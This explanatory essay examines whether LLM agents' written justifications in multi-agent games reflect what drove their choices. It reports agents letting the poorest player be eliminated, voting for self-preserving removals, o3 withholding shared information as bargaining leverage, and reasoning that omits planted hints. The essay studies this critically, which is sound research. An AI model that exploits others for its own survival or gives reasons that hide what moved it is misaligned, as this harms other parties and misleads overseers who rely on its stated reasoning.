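In the open condition, dividers knew that their interests conflicted with the other player's, and 74% gave up a dollar to choose the fair option, B. In the hidden condition, a coin flip had determined which version of the game they played. Dividers saw their own payoffs and could click a button for free to see the other player's. When interests did conflict, only 37% chose B.

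Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether dividers were only avoiding an extra click. In their version, dividers had to open a folder whether or not they chose to look, and even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. These percentages are rough because there were only 27 dividers, but the drop was at least as large as in the original experiment.

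Not looking is a convenient excuse because both options give the other player $3 on average when the divider doesn't know the version. Taking the extra dollar then seems to harm nobody. A divider who looks can make sure the other player gets $5 every time by choosing B when interests conflict and A when they align, but this means giving up a dollar half the time. Compared with this strategy, not looking and taking the extra dollar earns the divider 50 cents more on average and leaves the other player with $2 less.

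A divider in the open condition might explain, "I chose B because I wanted us both to do well." That reason fits the choice, but someone moved only by that wish would also click the button to reveal the payoffs, so hiding them should have made little difference. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who behave fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The experiment recorded choices rather than explanations, so it doesn't show that anyone misreported their motives. But it shows that a sincere appeal to fairness can leave out how strongly the choice depended on seeing the consequences.

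Many later studies found the same avoidance. In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) across 14 studies chose not to find out. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, hiding the payoffs raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points, and by about 32 points when dividers knew that the other player supported the same party. But the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% in the studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed. It fell sharply in one experiment when the payoffs appeared by default, and some studies found no effect.

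Wanting an excuse to be selfish may not be the only motive, either. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* put the same participants in several situations. About 23% avoided the information when they divided money between themselves and a charity. About 20% still avoided it when they chose between a fair and an efficient division among others, with no payoff of their own at stake. Some participants may not have been paying attention. The drop in fair choices is therefore stronger evidence that the stated reason was incomplete than evidence of what was missing.

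### What carries over to language models

The same method applies to agents. It is easier to use on them than on people because an agent can face the same prompt hundreds of times as if for the first time, unlike a shopper judging stockings. As a control, researchers should also change factors that turn out to have no effect, as in the power-saw experiment, and see whether agents cite them anyway.

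Nisbett and Wilson's observer test can also be used on agents. A second model could read a description of a public goods game with a sanction and predict how much the sanction affects contributions. If its predictions are as accurate as the agent's own account, that account may reflect only general knowledge about games.

Researchers should also distinguish reasons written before a choice from those written after it. An agent's private reasoning is closer to thinking aloud than a later justification is. But Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because of a theory about human short-term memory. A language model's text is part of how it reaches an answer, and much of the computation behind each word never appears as text. Researchers therefore need experiments on models to find out whether their written reasoning is reliable.

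Human memory is also a poor guide to how an agent handles a swapped choice. Participants in Sagana and colleagues' experiment could usually recover something close to their original rating, but an agent may have only its record to go on. Suppose a researcher changes "contribute 20" to "contribute 0" in that record, deletes the reasoning behind the original choice, and asks for an explanation. If the agent has only the edited record and defends the zero, it hasn't overlooked a memory of its real choice, though its answer does show how easily it can justify an action it didn't take.

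Explanations based on self-image need the same caution. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a study registered in 2026, has AI systems play the divider and choose whether to reveal the other party's payoff. If agents also leave it hidden and then choose selfishly, guilt would be only one possible explanation. They might be following the default, skipping a step the prompt doesn't require, or reproducing a pattern from human writing in their training data.

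## Experiments that change one condition and compare the justifications

The clearest reported case of similar justifications under opposite outcomes comes from a survival game. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) gave three agents 12 units of resources between them, usually in unequal shares, and up to three rounds to contribute a set amount to a common fund. If the fund is short after a round, a rule determines which agent is removed. If it is still short after the last round, no agent survives. One version of the rule removes the poorest agent and another removes the richest, while the rest of the prompt stays the same.

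An average of 2.72 of the three Gemini 3 Pro agents survived when the rule removed the richest agent, compared with 1.56 when it removed the poorest. Chen also used automatic labelling to find reasons that mentioned rank or exploiting others. These made up 44% of the reasons under one rule and 48% under the other, though Chen doesn't say which figure belongs to which rule. If both rules are equally common, finding such a reason raises the probability that the agent was under the rule with the higher figure only from 50% to 52%.

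Under the rule against the poorest, 48% of Gemini agents were lost, compared with 9% under the rule against the richest, a gap of 39 percentage points. Chen puts the difference in safety between the two rules at 60 points, which overstates how differently the agents fared. That figure compares the agents' losses under each rule with those of simulated cooperative players who sometimes make mistakes, and those players lose more agents under the rule against the richest (26%, compared with 4%).

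### One label for different reasons

Chen summarizes the result as "same words, different incidence", where incidence means whether the loss falls on the poor or the rich. But Chen compared how often one label applied, and justifications with that label could be worded very differently. Under the rule against the poorest, one agent wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant". Under the rule against the richest, another wrote of "making them the richest and risking their death instead of mine". Both agents wrote about rank, but a reader could tell from these sentences which rule was in force.

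The label was therefore probably too coarse. Chen's closer reading of other models' texts supports this. In failed games under the rule against the richest, 55% of GPT-4.1 mini's first-round texts were about not finishing richest. In failed games where the rule picked its victim at random, GPT-5.1 agents argued in 49% of their first-round texts that contributing could not lower their own risk. Labels this specific might have separated Gemini's reasons too.

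The agents may also have had the same aim under both rules. Suppose they hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 6. If the rule removes the richest, the agent with 6 units can save itself by paying in everything, which fills the fund and also saves the other two. If the rule removes the poorest, the same agent is safe and can keep its money while the agent with 1 unit is removed. In both cases, the agent could truthfully write that it wanted to avoid the rank that gets removed.

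The justifications may also be boilerplate. The prompt told agents to survive and become the richest, so an agent could write about rank simply because rank was in the instructions. A researcher would have to compare the justifications under different goals to test this, but Chen reports the two label rates only for the competitive goal and only for Gemini 3 Pro. Chen chose that model for close study because its results differed most between rules. Four of the other six models lost more agents under the rule against the richest, so most of them did not share Gemini's pattern of outcomes.

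### Deleting the sentence that names the victim

Chen then looked for the cause by changing the prompt while keeping the game the same. GPT-5.1 agents played a one-round version under the rule that targeted the poorest, and the prompt either included or omitted the sentence saying whom the rule would remove. A poorest agent was removed in 81% of games with the sentence and 22% without it. Average contributions rose from 29% of what the fund needed to 129% when the sentence was omitted.

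Chen concludes that naming the victim drives the exploitation, rather than the payoffs, which were the same in both conditions. This goes too far, because the sentence naming the victim also gave agents information they could use. An agent that cares only about its own survival can't work out that withholding is safe unless it knows whom the rule removes. Deleting the sentence would therefore change that agent's choice even if the wording itself had no effect.

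Games with three rounds, where agents could see who was eliminated first, support this reading. Much of the exploitation returned even when the prompt didn't name the victim: a poorest agent was eliminated in 65% of these games, compared with 87% when the prompt did name the victim. In 65% of the texts written after a first elimination, agents explicitly inferred the hidden rule. These results are good evidence that the justifications aren't pure boilerplate, at least for GPT-5.1.

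Removing the dramatic language but keeping the information barely changed the rate at which the poorest agents dropped out, which was 84%. Replacing the competitive goal with a cooperative one reduced it to 68%. The stated goal therefore explains only part of the agents' behavior, because they often let the poorest drop out even without an instruction to become the richest.

In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), four models played a repeated public goods game. Their tendency to cooperate changed significantly depending on whether they were told they faced "another AI agent" or themselves. The paper suggests that agents might "unconsciously" discriminate against each other, but the change in choices can't show that this is unconscious, because an agent might reason openly that a copy of itself will choose as it does. Several models did so when Kundu and colleagues gave them a similarity score.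 Checking whether the opponent's identity influenced the agents without their mentioning it would require reading what they wrote.

### Voting to remove a member

In the next experiment, agents voted on a law and then gave a reason for their vote. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended the fishing simulation GovSim so that five agents could write their own laws as short computer programs. Before each vote, software ran the proposed law on a copy of the game and showed the voters its immediate effects. In the harshest version, the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 fish per round. Each agent needed 7 to survive, so without savings the catch could support only four of the five.

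Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member but almost never passed them. To find out why, Rehm took a law that one agent had written during a game and put edited versions of it to a vote. When fish stocks fell below a threshold, the law capped catches and removed any agent that could not meet its needs. A high threshold triggered the removal at once, and the preview showed which agent would be removed. When the threshold was low, the removal would happen only if stocks fell to 10 in a later round, so the preview showed no effects.

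Across eight models, 8.3% of ballots approved the law when the preview named a victim, and 54.7% did when the removal was deferred. Rehm also tested a harmless version, which raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. This version was approved on 60.1% of ballots when it took effect at once and 63.0% when it was deferred. Deferral therefore raised approval much more when the law removed an agent than when it helped one.

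Voters had noticed the removal. When they saw a one-sentence summary of the deferred law, 66.7% of their reasons mentioned that it would remove someone, by a keyword measure, and 80.0% did when they saw the program itself. Only 2.7% of the reasons for votes on the harmless version mentioned a removal. The reasons changed with the content of the law, so they were not fixed boilerplate.

Whether an agent mentioned the removal was a poor guide to how it voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B approved the law on every ballot that mentioned the removal. GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it in 95% of its reasons and never approved the law when it did. The keyword count treats these reasons as alike, although the agents may have said quite different things about the removal.

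Showing voters the program instead of the summary made them mention the removal more often and cut approval of the deferred law from 74.3% to 35.4%. Approval of the harmless version fell almost as much, from 80.8% to 45.2%, so a better understanding of the removal does not explain most of the drop.

Rehm doesn't report how often reasons mentioned the removal when the preview named a victim, so the experiment can't show whether agents justified approval and rejection in similar terms. The same ballot also asked whether the voter saw any moral cost, which allows a rough comparison. Voters answered yes on 92.6% of ballots when the preview named a victim and on 74.4% when the removal was deferred, a drop of 18 points. Approval was 46 points higher when the removal was deferred.

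### Timing, names and self-interest

Deferring the removal both delayed the harm and took the victim's name off the ballot. In a follow-up, Rehm varied the two separately. The table shows the share of ballots that approved the law.

| | Ballot does not name the victim | Ballot names the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal in a later crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing made the larger difference. Voters had a sensible reason to care about it, because a deferred removal might never happen. In the live games, 66 laws passed with a deferred removal, but only 24 of those games removed anyone. A voter who wrote that the law protects the lake and removes someone only as a last resort could have been giving its full, real reason. In that case, the two ballots offered different choices.

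The effect of naming the agent is harder to reconcile with such a reason. Naming the agent that the deferred law would remove lowered approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when that agent was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was another agent. The information on the ballot already showed which agent was short of fish, so a careful voter could have guessed who was at risk, but most evidently didn't or didn't act on the guess.

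An agent that approved the version without its name might say that it wanted to save the community, which could be true but omit how much its approval depended on not seeing its name. Its behavior would resemble that of the people who divided money fairly only when the other player's payoff was in plain view, although the voters, unlike those people, did not choose what to look at. Comparing the justifications the agent writes for ballots with and without its name would show whether they omit this influence.

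Voters also cast their votes before writing one or two sentences of explanation. Rehm used the models' standard mode for these ballots, so the explanations are after-the-fact justifications.

### The same moral concern with opposite votes

Moral concern separated the votes even less in another of Rehm's experiments. Agents voted on a simpler law that permanently removed one agent, who was always named on the ballot. Rehm began some of the prompts with a short note and collected 5,760 ballots across eight models. When the lake could not feed everyone and the law would remove the voter, approval was 34% without a note, 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community, and 2.5% with a note telling agents to put their own survival first.

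Yet agents reported moral concern almost equally often with either note, on 94.6% of all ballots with the communal note and 93.1% with the self-interested one, even though the outcomes were opposite. Agents were asked whether they saw any moral cost, even if they voted yes, and almost every agent can truthfully say yes when a law would remove someone. Their answers show whether they noticed a cost but not how much it affected their votes, so they are hard to count as justifications.

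It is also unclear which part of the communal note changed the votes. The note contained praise for cooperation, an endorsement of removing members, and a promise that the community's survival would reward their sacrifice. An agent might have been following an instruction or responding to the promise. Rehm therefore treats the result as an upper limit on how far framing can move a vote. Finding out what changed the votes would require testing the praise, the endorsement and the promise separately.

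The written reasons on these ballots are more informative than the yes-or-no answers. Five models voted on the same ballots with and without private reasoning beforehand. In 252 cases the vote changed from no to yes. Rehm searched both sets of reasons for keywords, with these results:

| Topic in the reason | When the agent voted no | When it voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 87% | 83% |
| Necessity | 30% | 56% |
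| Self-preservation | 29% | 51% |
| An explicit trade-off | 34% | 57% |
| Procedure | 15% | 4% |

Agents mentioned harm almost equally often whether they voted yes or no, so counting only those mentions would have made their justifications look nearly the same. The justifications differed in the other rows, where agents that voted yes wrote more often that the removal was necessary or worth the harm.

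These differences don't establish that necessity changed the votes. Rehm compared only ballots on which the vote had changed, and an explanation written after a vote usually fits the vote. An agent that switched to yes for some other reason would still have to defend removing a member, and "it was necessary" is the obvious defense. Rehm treats the comparison as exploratory and as evidence only about language.

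### A visible cap and an appeal to the common good

A smaller change in information can alter behavior when the rule stays fixed. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and then requested an amount. If the requests totaled more than 100, the program divided the supply in proportion to them. In two conditions, the program treated any request above 30 as 30, but only one of the prompts gave that number.

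Showing agents the number 30 led some that needed less to request exactly 30. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to maximize their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 out of 256 among agents told to maximize the group's total welfare. When the prompt added that 30 was a ceiling and that agents should request only what they needed, no agent in either group requested exactly 30.

The effect is real but small, and Abdullah X compares the requests but not the reasons given for them, which leaves several explanations open. The cap may have acted as an anchor that pulled requests toward it. If so, an agent that wrote only about securing enough for its task left out part of why it requested that amount. Or the agent might have read the cap as a fair share or a permitted amount, and said so. Comparing the justifications from the two conditions could help distinguish these explanations,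 because an agent can mention the cap only if it knows about it.

The same paper reports a separate result for GPT-4.1 Mini agents in a condition with no cap. Agents whose goal was their own payoff requested what they needed, and the division was 99.7% efficient. When the goal was the group's welfare, agents overclaimed heavily and efficiency fell to 82.5%. Some of them wrote that caring about total welfare justified basing their request on the needs of the whole system.

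Suppose each of the four agents needs 25 units for its task. If every agent asks for 25, each gets what it needs. If one agent reasons that the group needs 100 units and asks for 100, the requests total 175. That agent then receives about 57 units and the other three about 14 each, so it has exploited them while citing the group's needs as its reason.

The agent may have been trying to help the group, as it said, and drawn the wrong conclusion about what to request. A selfish agent would have gained nothing obvious by claiming to care about the group, since the same model made accurate requests when it was instructed to be selfish. But the prompt included the instruction to maximize total welfare, so the agent could also have repeated it as boilerplate after choosing a number for another reason.

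A researcher could explain in the prompt that an oversized request takes resources from tasks that need them. An agent really trying to raise total welfare should then ask for less. Telling agents to request only what the task needs eliminated overclaiming under a visible cap, but an agent could obey that instruction whatever its aim. Abdullah X noticed the pattern only after the main analysis and presents it as a hypothesis for a future experiment.

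### More cooperative words, less cooperation

In the last of these experiments, the agents' words and behavior appear to move in opposite directions. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds at a time. Some groups had no special instructions, while in others a persona prompt told two of the five agents to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. The researchers then counted words such as "trust" and "mutual" in the agents' explanations.

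They tested three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but do not reason at length before they answer. The last column of the table covers only the agents without the persona.

| Models | Cooperative words per 100, no personas | Cooperative words per 100, two personas | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 1.26 | +9 points |
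| Instruction-tuned | 1.63 | 2.95 | −10 points |

Cooperative words became about 80% more common in both kinds of model, but the agents without the persona cooperated more in one kind and less in the other. If these results are taken at face value, the instruction-tuned agents talked more about cooperation while cooperating less.

The table can't support that conclusion, however, because the word counts are for whole groups. They may include the two agents whose prompts told them to cooperate. In groups where all five agents had the persona, the instruction-tuned models used an average of 6.72 cooperative words per 100. If two agents wrote at that rate and the other three still wrote at 1.63, the group's average would be:

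0.4 × 6.72 + 0.6 × 1.63 = 3.67

The actual figure, 2.95, is lower, so the two personas could account for the whole increase, and the other three agents may even have used fewer cooperative words than before. The same calculation for the reasoning models gives 1.66, also above the observed 1.26. Both estimates depend on all the agents writing explanations of similar length and the personas using the same language in mixed groups. Even so, the words and the behavior may come from different agents.

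With no personas present, Gemma used 3.18 cooperative words per 100 and Llama 0.08, so almost all the cooperative words in the average for instruction-tuned models came from Gemma. The count would also include "cooperate" in a justification such as "The other player will probably cooperate, so I should defect", which argues for exploitation.

The full texts of one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, are more revealing. In games against a fixed opponent, Qwen often calculated the expected payoff of a single round, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, and gave that as its reason for defecting. Jung and colleagues suspected that this focus on a single round was causing the defections. They kept the payoffs the same but added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the game. Without the reminder, Qwen's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher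 against generous opponents than against exploitative ones. With it, the gap was 80 points, and Qwen cooperated more steadily with the generous opponents.

That is what one would expect if the one-round calculation was a real cause of Qwen's defections. But it can't have decided every move, because an agent that always followed it would defect against everyone, and Qwen already treated generous opponents much better before the reminder. The calculation seems to explain some of Qwen's choices, but not why it responded to the opponent's behavior in other rounds.

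In the five-agent groups with two personas, the reminder also made Qwen cooperate more, but Qwen's ratio of cooperative words to words about defection rose only from 1.18 to 1.35. Qwen's stated goal would have been no better a guide to the change in its behavior, because the prompt told it to maximize its total score with and without the reminder.

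## Counting the reasons agents give when they cooperate or defect

Agents often give different reasons when they cooperate than when they defect. Researchers found this by sorting hundreds or thousands of texts into types of reason and comparing how often each type appears. Some of the differences are very large, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* concludes from one of them that certain models deliberately refuse to help others. Whether that follows depends on how the researchers produced the counts and which agents they compared.

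### From texts to percentages

The researcher first collects the agents' written explanations. In the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents played 15 rounds per game, and most models played five games. That gives 525 explanations of contributions for each of those models. Agents also explained which group they joined and, if that group had sanctions, whom they rewarded or punished.

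The next step is to define the categories. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used 15, sorted into four families: economic reasoning, social cooperation, risk management, and control and strategy. An agent makes a "cooperative argument", for example, when it justifies its decision at least partly as a way to foster better cooperation. "Payoff maximization" covers any belief that the decision will raise future payoffs.

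An LLM judge, here GPT-4o, then reads each text along with the definitions and returns every category that fits. A text can receive several labels or none, so the category percentages don't add up to 100. Searching for keywords is cheaper and always gives the same result for the same text, but it ignores how a word is used.

Once every text has its labels, the researcher compares how often each one appears among agents that cooperated and agents that defected. People should also label a sample of the texts without seeing the judge's answers. Simple agreement between the two can be misleading when a label is common. If a judge and a person each apply a label to 90% of texts at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, because both apply it to 81% and both leave it off 1%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

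kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agree on 90% of texts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention manual validation but give no agreement figure. They rely on earlier research in which models' labels matched people's well on other material. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026) and Kundu and colleagues later adapted the method with other judges, but neither study reports how well the judge's labels match people's. In all three studies, the judge came from the same model family as some of the agents it judged.

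### A gap between models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grouped their models by how contributions changed over the game. In the first group, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B became more cooperative. In the second, cooperation collapsed; o1-mini is the only model they name from it. The judge found cooperative arguments in 91.5% of the first group's explanations of their contributions and 28.1% of the second's, the gap of 63.4 percentage points mentioned earlier.

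If a text is equally likely to come from either group, finding a cooperative argument in it raises the probability that it came from the cooperative group to about 77%. Arguments for free-riding are rarer but are much stronger evidence of which group wrote the text, since they appeared in 28.3% of the defecting group's texts and only 0.1% of the cooperative group's.

The size of the difference depends on which reasons a researcher counts and which decision the agents are explaining. The table compares two of the four families.

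| Decision | Economic reasons: cooperative group | Economic reasons: defecting group | Social reasons: cooperative group | Social reasons: defecting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which group to join | 94.5% | 94.5% | 84.6% | 42.9% |
| How much to contribute | 86.4% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 33.1% |
| Whom to reward or punish | 24.0% | 11.6% | 91.2% | 82.6% |

Economic reasons for joining a group were equally common among agents that behaved in opposite ways, but the same texts differ clearly in their social reasons. That difference nearly disappears in the last row, perhaps because only agents that joined the group with sanctions could reward or punish anyone. The o1-mini agents joined it just 28% of the time, so their texts in that row may come from the rounds in which they were most willing to cooperate.

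The 63-point gap is between models, and there may be no such gap within any one model. The o1-mini agents contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in 24% of cases. Suppose that 24 out of 100 texts accompany these large contributions and that 28 contain a cooperative argument. If all 24 are among those 28, the argument is an excellent indicator of a large contribution. If the argument appears in 28% of texts whatever the contribution, it doesn't help predict what o1-mini contributes. The overall figure is 28% in both cases, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report how often the argument accompanies large and small contributions.

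Results from the other models suggest that writing habits account for some of the gap, since agents that contributed similar amounts on average differed in how often they gave cooperative arguments. At its low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 and 11.1 tokens, and 72.1% of its texts contained cooperative arguments. At its high setting it contributed 12.6 tokens, and o1-preview contributed 9.2, but only 40.0% of the texts from these two agents contained such arguments.

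The 95% confidence interval for the defecting group runs from 22.7% to 32.2%. Because o1-mini is the only model in that group, the interval measures how much o1-mini's texts vary from game to game, not how often defecting agents in general would use cooperative arguments.

### Labels that follow the action

A judge can also report a difference between the reasons for cooperating and defecting that isn't in the reasons themselves. Agents often mention their action in the explanation, as Llama did when it began, "Contributing 20 tokens in Round 6 seems like the best strategy." A judge may label the motive as cooperative because the explanation mentions a large contribution.

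Random labeling mistakes usually make a real gap between groups look smaller, but mistakes that depend on the agent's action can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half the texts in each group contain a cooperative argument and the judge recognizes all of them, but it also wrongly labels 40% of the remaining texts as cooperative if they announce a large contribution. The judge will then find cooperative arguments in 70% of the texts from agents that contribute a lot and 50% of the texts from those that don't.

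Some definitions make this mistake easy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define free-riding as the "deliberate minimization of contributions" to benefit from others' efforts, which partly describes the action. An agent that announces a contribution of zero already meets half the definition, so cooperative agents, unsurprisingly, almost never received this label.

The judge doesn't seem to have applied the free-riding label automatically to low contributions, however. The o1-mini agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, but the judge gave that label to only 28% of their explanations. To measure how much the action affects the labels, a researcher could remove the amounts from the texts before the judge reads them, or replace "20 tokens" with "0 tokens" and leave the rest unchanged. If the labels change, they depend partly on the amount contributed.

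### Reasons that follow the situation

Comparing the same models under different rules avoids the problem of differences between models. Tewolde and colleagues did this with five models, one of which played both with and without written reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas and were told to maximize their own points. In the repetition condition, the same players met round after round. In the reputation condition, players met new partners each round and could see those partners' past behavior. Another condition let players have a mediator with a published plan decide for them, and another let them agree to contracts that attached payments to particular actions.

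The agents' reasons varied too much with the rules to be boilerplate. Assessments of trust and attempts to influence what others would do later were common under repetition and reputation but barely appeared in the other conditions. Uncertainty about the other players was unusually common under reputation, at 58%.

But the agents did not cooperate most where they wrote most about trust. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

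| Condition | Average payoff | Trust and influence in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% | rare |
| Reputation (two versions) | 23% and 32% | common |
| Repetition | 59% | common |
| Mediator | 70% | rare |
| Contract | 80% | rare |

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that agents wrote about whatever the prompt made relevant. They had a partner's record to assess or later rounds to influence only under repetition and reputation. The trust label also covers both "I can trust this player" and "I can't", so agents that drew opposite conclusions would get the same label. Under mediators and contracts, the judge read only the reasoning for the final decision, so the count excluded any reasoning about trust from when agents proposed or voted on a contract.

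Under these rules, the reasons agents most often gave for cooperating were their own payoff and equilibrium play, meaning the best response to what rational opponents would do. These are also natural reasons to defect when there is no added rule, so they don't explain why agents choose differently between conditions.

One of the counts, for reciprocity (responding to others in kind), does fit the agents' behavior fairly well. Agents occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. Under reputation, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers, the opposite of what reciprocity predicts. The match isn't perfect, because the agents defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time and may have been retaliating without describing it that way.

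Kundu and colleagues varied only the stated similarity between the two players, so differences in model or rules can't explain the trend in the reasons. A small Gemini model classified the reasons, with separate categories for different views of the other player's decision. As similarity rose, the models went from treating that decision as independent of their own, to treating it as correlated, to treating it as something they could predict. The models rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff at any level of similarity, even where they cooperated every time.

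This is better evidence than a comparison between models, but the prompt contained the similarity score, so an agent that writes about how alike the players are may only be repeating what it was told. The increase in superrational reasoning, which assumes that similar players decide alike, is also hard to interpret. At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that both players reason identically and will therefore both defect. That seems to count as superrational reasoning, although the name suggests cooperation. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80% and fell to zero above that level.

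Sometimes an agent's choice depends on a detail too small for the categories to capture reliably. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated in two separate runs that cooperating and defecting would earn the same. It cooperated in one run because that made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because that was safer if the similarity score was slightly off. Both justifications are about maximizing points when decisions are correlated, and perhaps only the "risk aversion" label would separate them.

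### The same choices without written reasons

Some agents make much the same choices when they don't write down reasons first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the game's wording mattered by presenting it as a community project. This version also asked for the contribution before the reasons. Llama-3.3-70B does no private reasoning, so if it followed the format, it committed to an amount before explaining it. It contributed 18.79 tokens on average, compared with 18.71 when the reasons came first. This was a single game, and after the first round the agents could see their reasons from earlier rounds in their own records.

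Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results in two other studies. When Kundu and colleagues asked it only for a decision, it still switched from defection to cooperation as similarity rose. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, it earned 65% on the payoff scale under repetition without written reasoning and 63% with it. With a mediator, it earned 85% without written reasoning and 87% with it.

In these cases, the agents evidently didn't need to write out their reasons to make their usual choices. The reasons they wrote may still have been accurate, but counting them can't show whether they were.

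### Did agents withhold information on purpose?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* draws the strongest causal conclusion from a count of reasons. In its experiment, ten agents worked at a fictional company. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and they kept a copy. The agents' prompt included instructions to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate. No agent gained by refusing to share, so this was not a social dilemma.

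The researchers compared eight models with a simple program that always requested, shared and submitted everything it could. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%. To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' private thoughts for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They called these "hard defection". They left out phrases such as "wait for", since an agent may be waiting for a reply.

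The search flagged 39.3% of o3's thoughts and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one thought, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The paper concludes that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini performed poorly because they made deliberate strategic choices, rather than by accident or misunderstanding.

Besides counting reasons, the researchers ran an experiment in which the system automatically sent every request an agent needed to make, so agents mainly had to decide whether to share. In another, the system automatically answered every request, and the three models completed 92% to 95% as many tasks as the program. This shows that the models could do the work when others shared.

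Two further experiments each made one addition to the original setup. One added plain instructions to share on request, and the other added a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece shared. The table compares the results with the proportion of flagged thoughts.

| Model | Flagged thoughts | Output with automatic requests (% of program) | Gain from instructions | Gain from bonus |
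|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 15.2% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 18.6% | +99% | +75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 70.5% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 30.1% | +64% | +20% |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 17.2% | +25% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 86.4% | +21% | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 99.1% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 90.7% | +6% | −5% |

The count for o3-mini contradicts the paper's conclusion. Its output with automatic requests was about as low as o3's, but only one in a thousand of its thoughts mentioned anything the researchers classed as hard defection. Either o3-mini withheld information without writing about it, or its output was low for some other reason.

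The second explanation is more likely, because automatic requests disrupted more than sharing. They should have made the work easier, but o3-mini's output fell from 50% of the program's to 17%. Its agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, compared with 95% in the ordinary game, and failing to submit these tasks doesn't withhold information from other agents. Perhaps the many requests distracted them. If so, low output in this experiment is a poor measure of how willing a model is to share.

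Some of o3's thoughts also suggest a misunderstanding. In one, it planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", as if sending information meant losing it. The instructions to share raised o3's output by 83%, although they offered no reward for sharing. An agent determined to bargain would still have had the same reason to withhold information, so o3 may not have realized that its original instructions required it to share freely.

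The thoughts may not have guided the actions, either. The paper says the agent reasons before selecting its actions, but the sample reply in the prompt lists the actions first, so an agent that followed it would have written its thoughts after its decisions. Earlier thoughts also stayed in the prompt, so a word like "leverage" could carry over from one round to the next. The search for that word would also have flagged a harmless plan to "leverage the directory".

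Even so, o3 wrote more about bargaining than any other model, and this probably reflects a real motive. If o3 treated information as something to sell, paying for it should have worked better than asking for it. Its agents completed an average of 34 tasks in the ordinary game, 63 with the instructions and 100 with the bonus. Every other model gained more from the instructions than from the bonus.

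GPT-5-mini is a less convincing case. It also used market terms, about 14 per 1,000 words, compared with 27 for o3 and fewer than 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. But plain instructions doubled its output, and the bonus helped it less. Unclear instructions may have held it back more than getting nothing in return.

The bonus could instead have worked by signaling to o3 that sharing was important. Searching o3's thoughts again in the games with the bonus and the games with the instructions would help to settle this. If o3 shared because the bonus rewarded it, o3 should mention the bonus when deciding whether to send something, and should still talk about leverage when given only the instructions. If both changes only made the task clearer, o3 should talk about leverage less in both sets of games.

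## Whether the text names the factor that moved the choice

Counting the reasons agents give for cooperating or defecting can't reveal an influence they leave out. To find an omission, a researcher has to know what influenced the choice before reading the text. The simplest way is to add a possible influence to the prompt, confirm that it changes the model's answers, and count how often the text cites it as a reason.

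### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options, much as the shoppers in the stockings survey never mentioned position.

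Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time.

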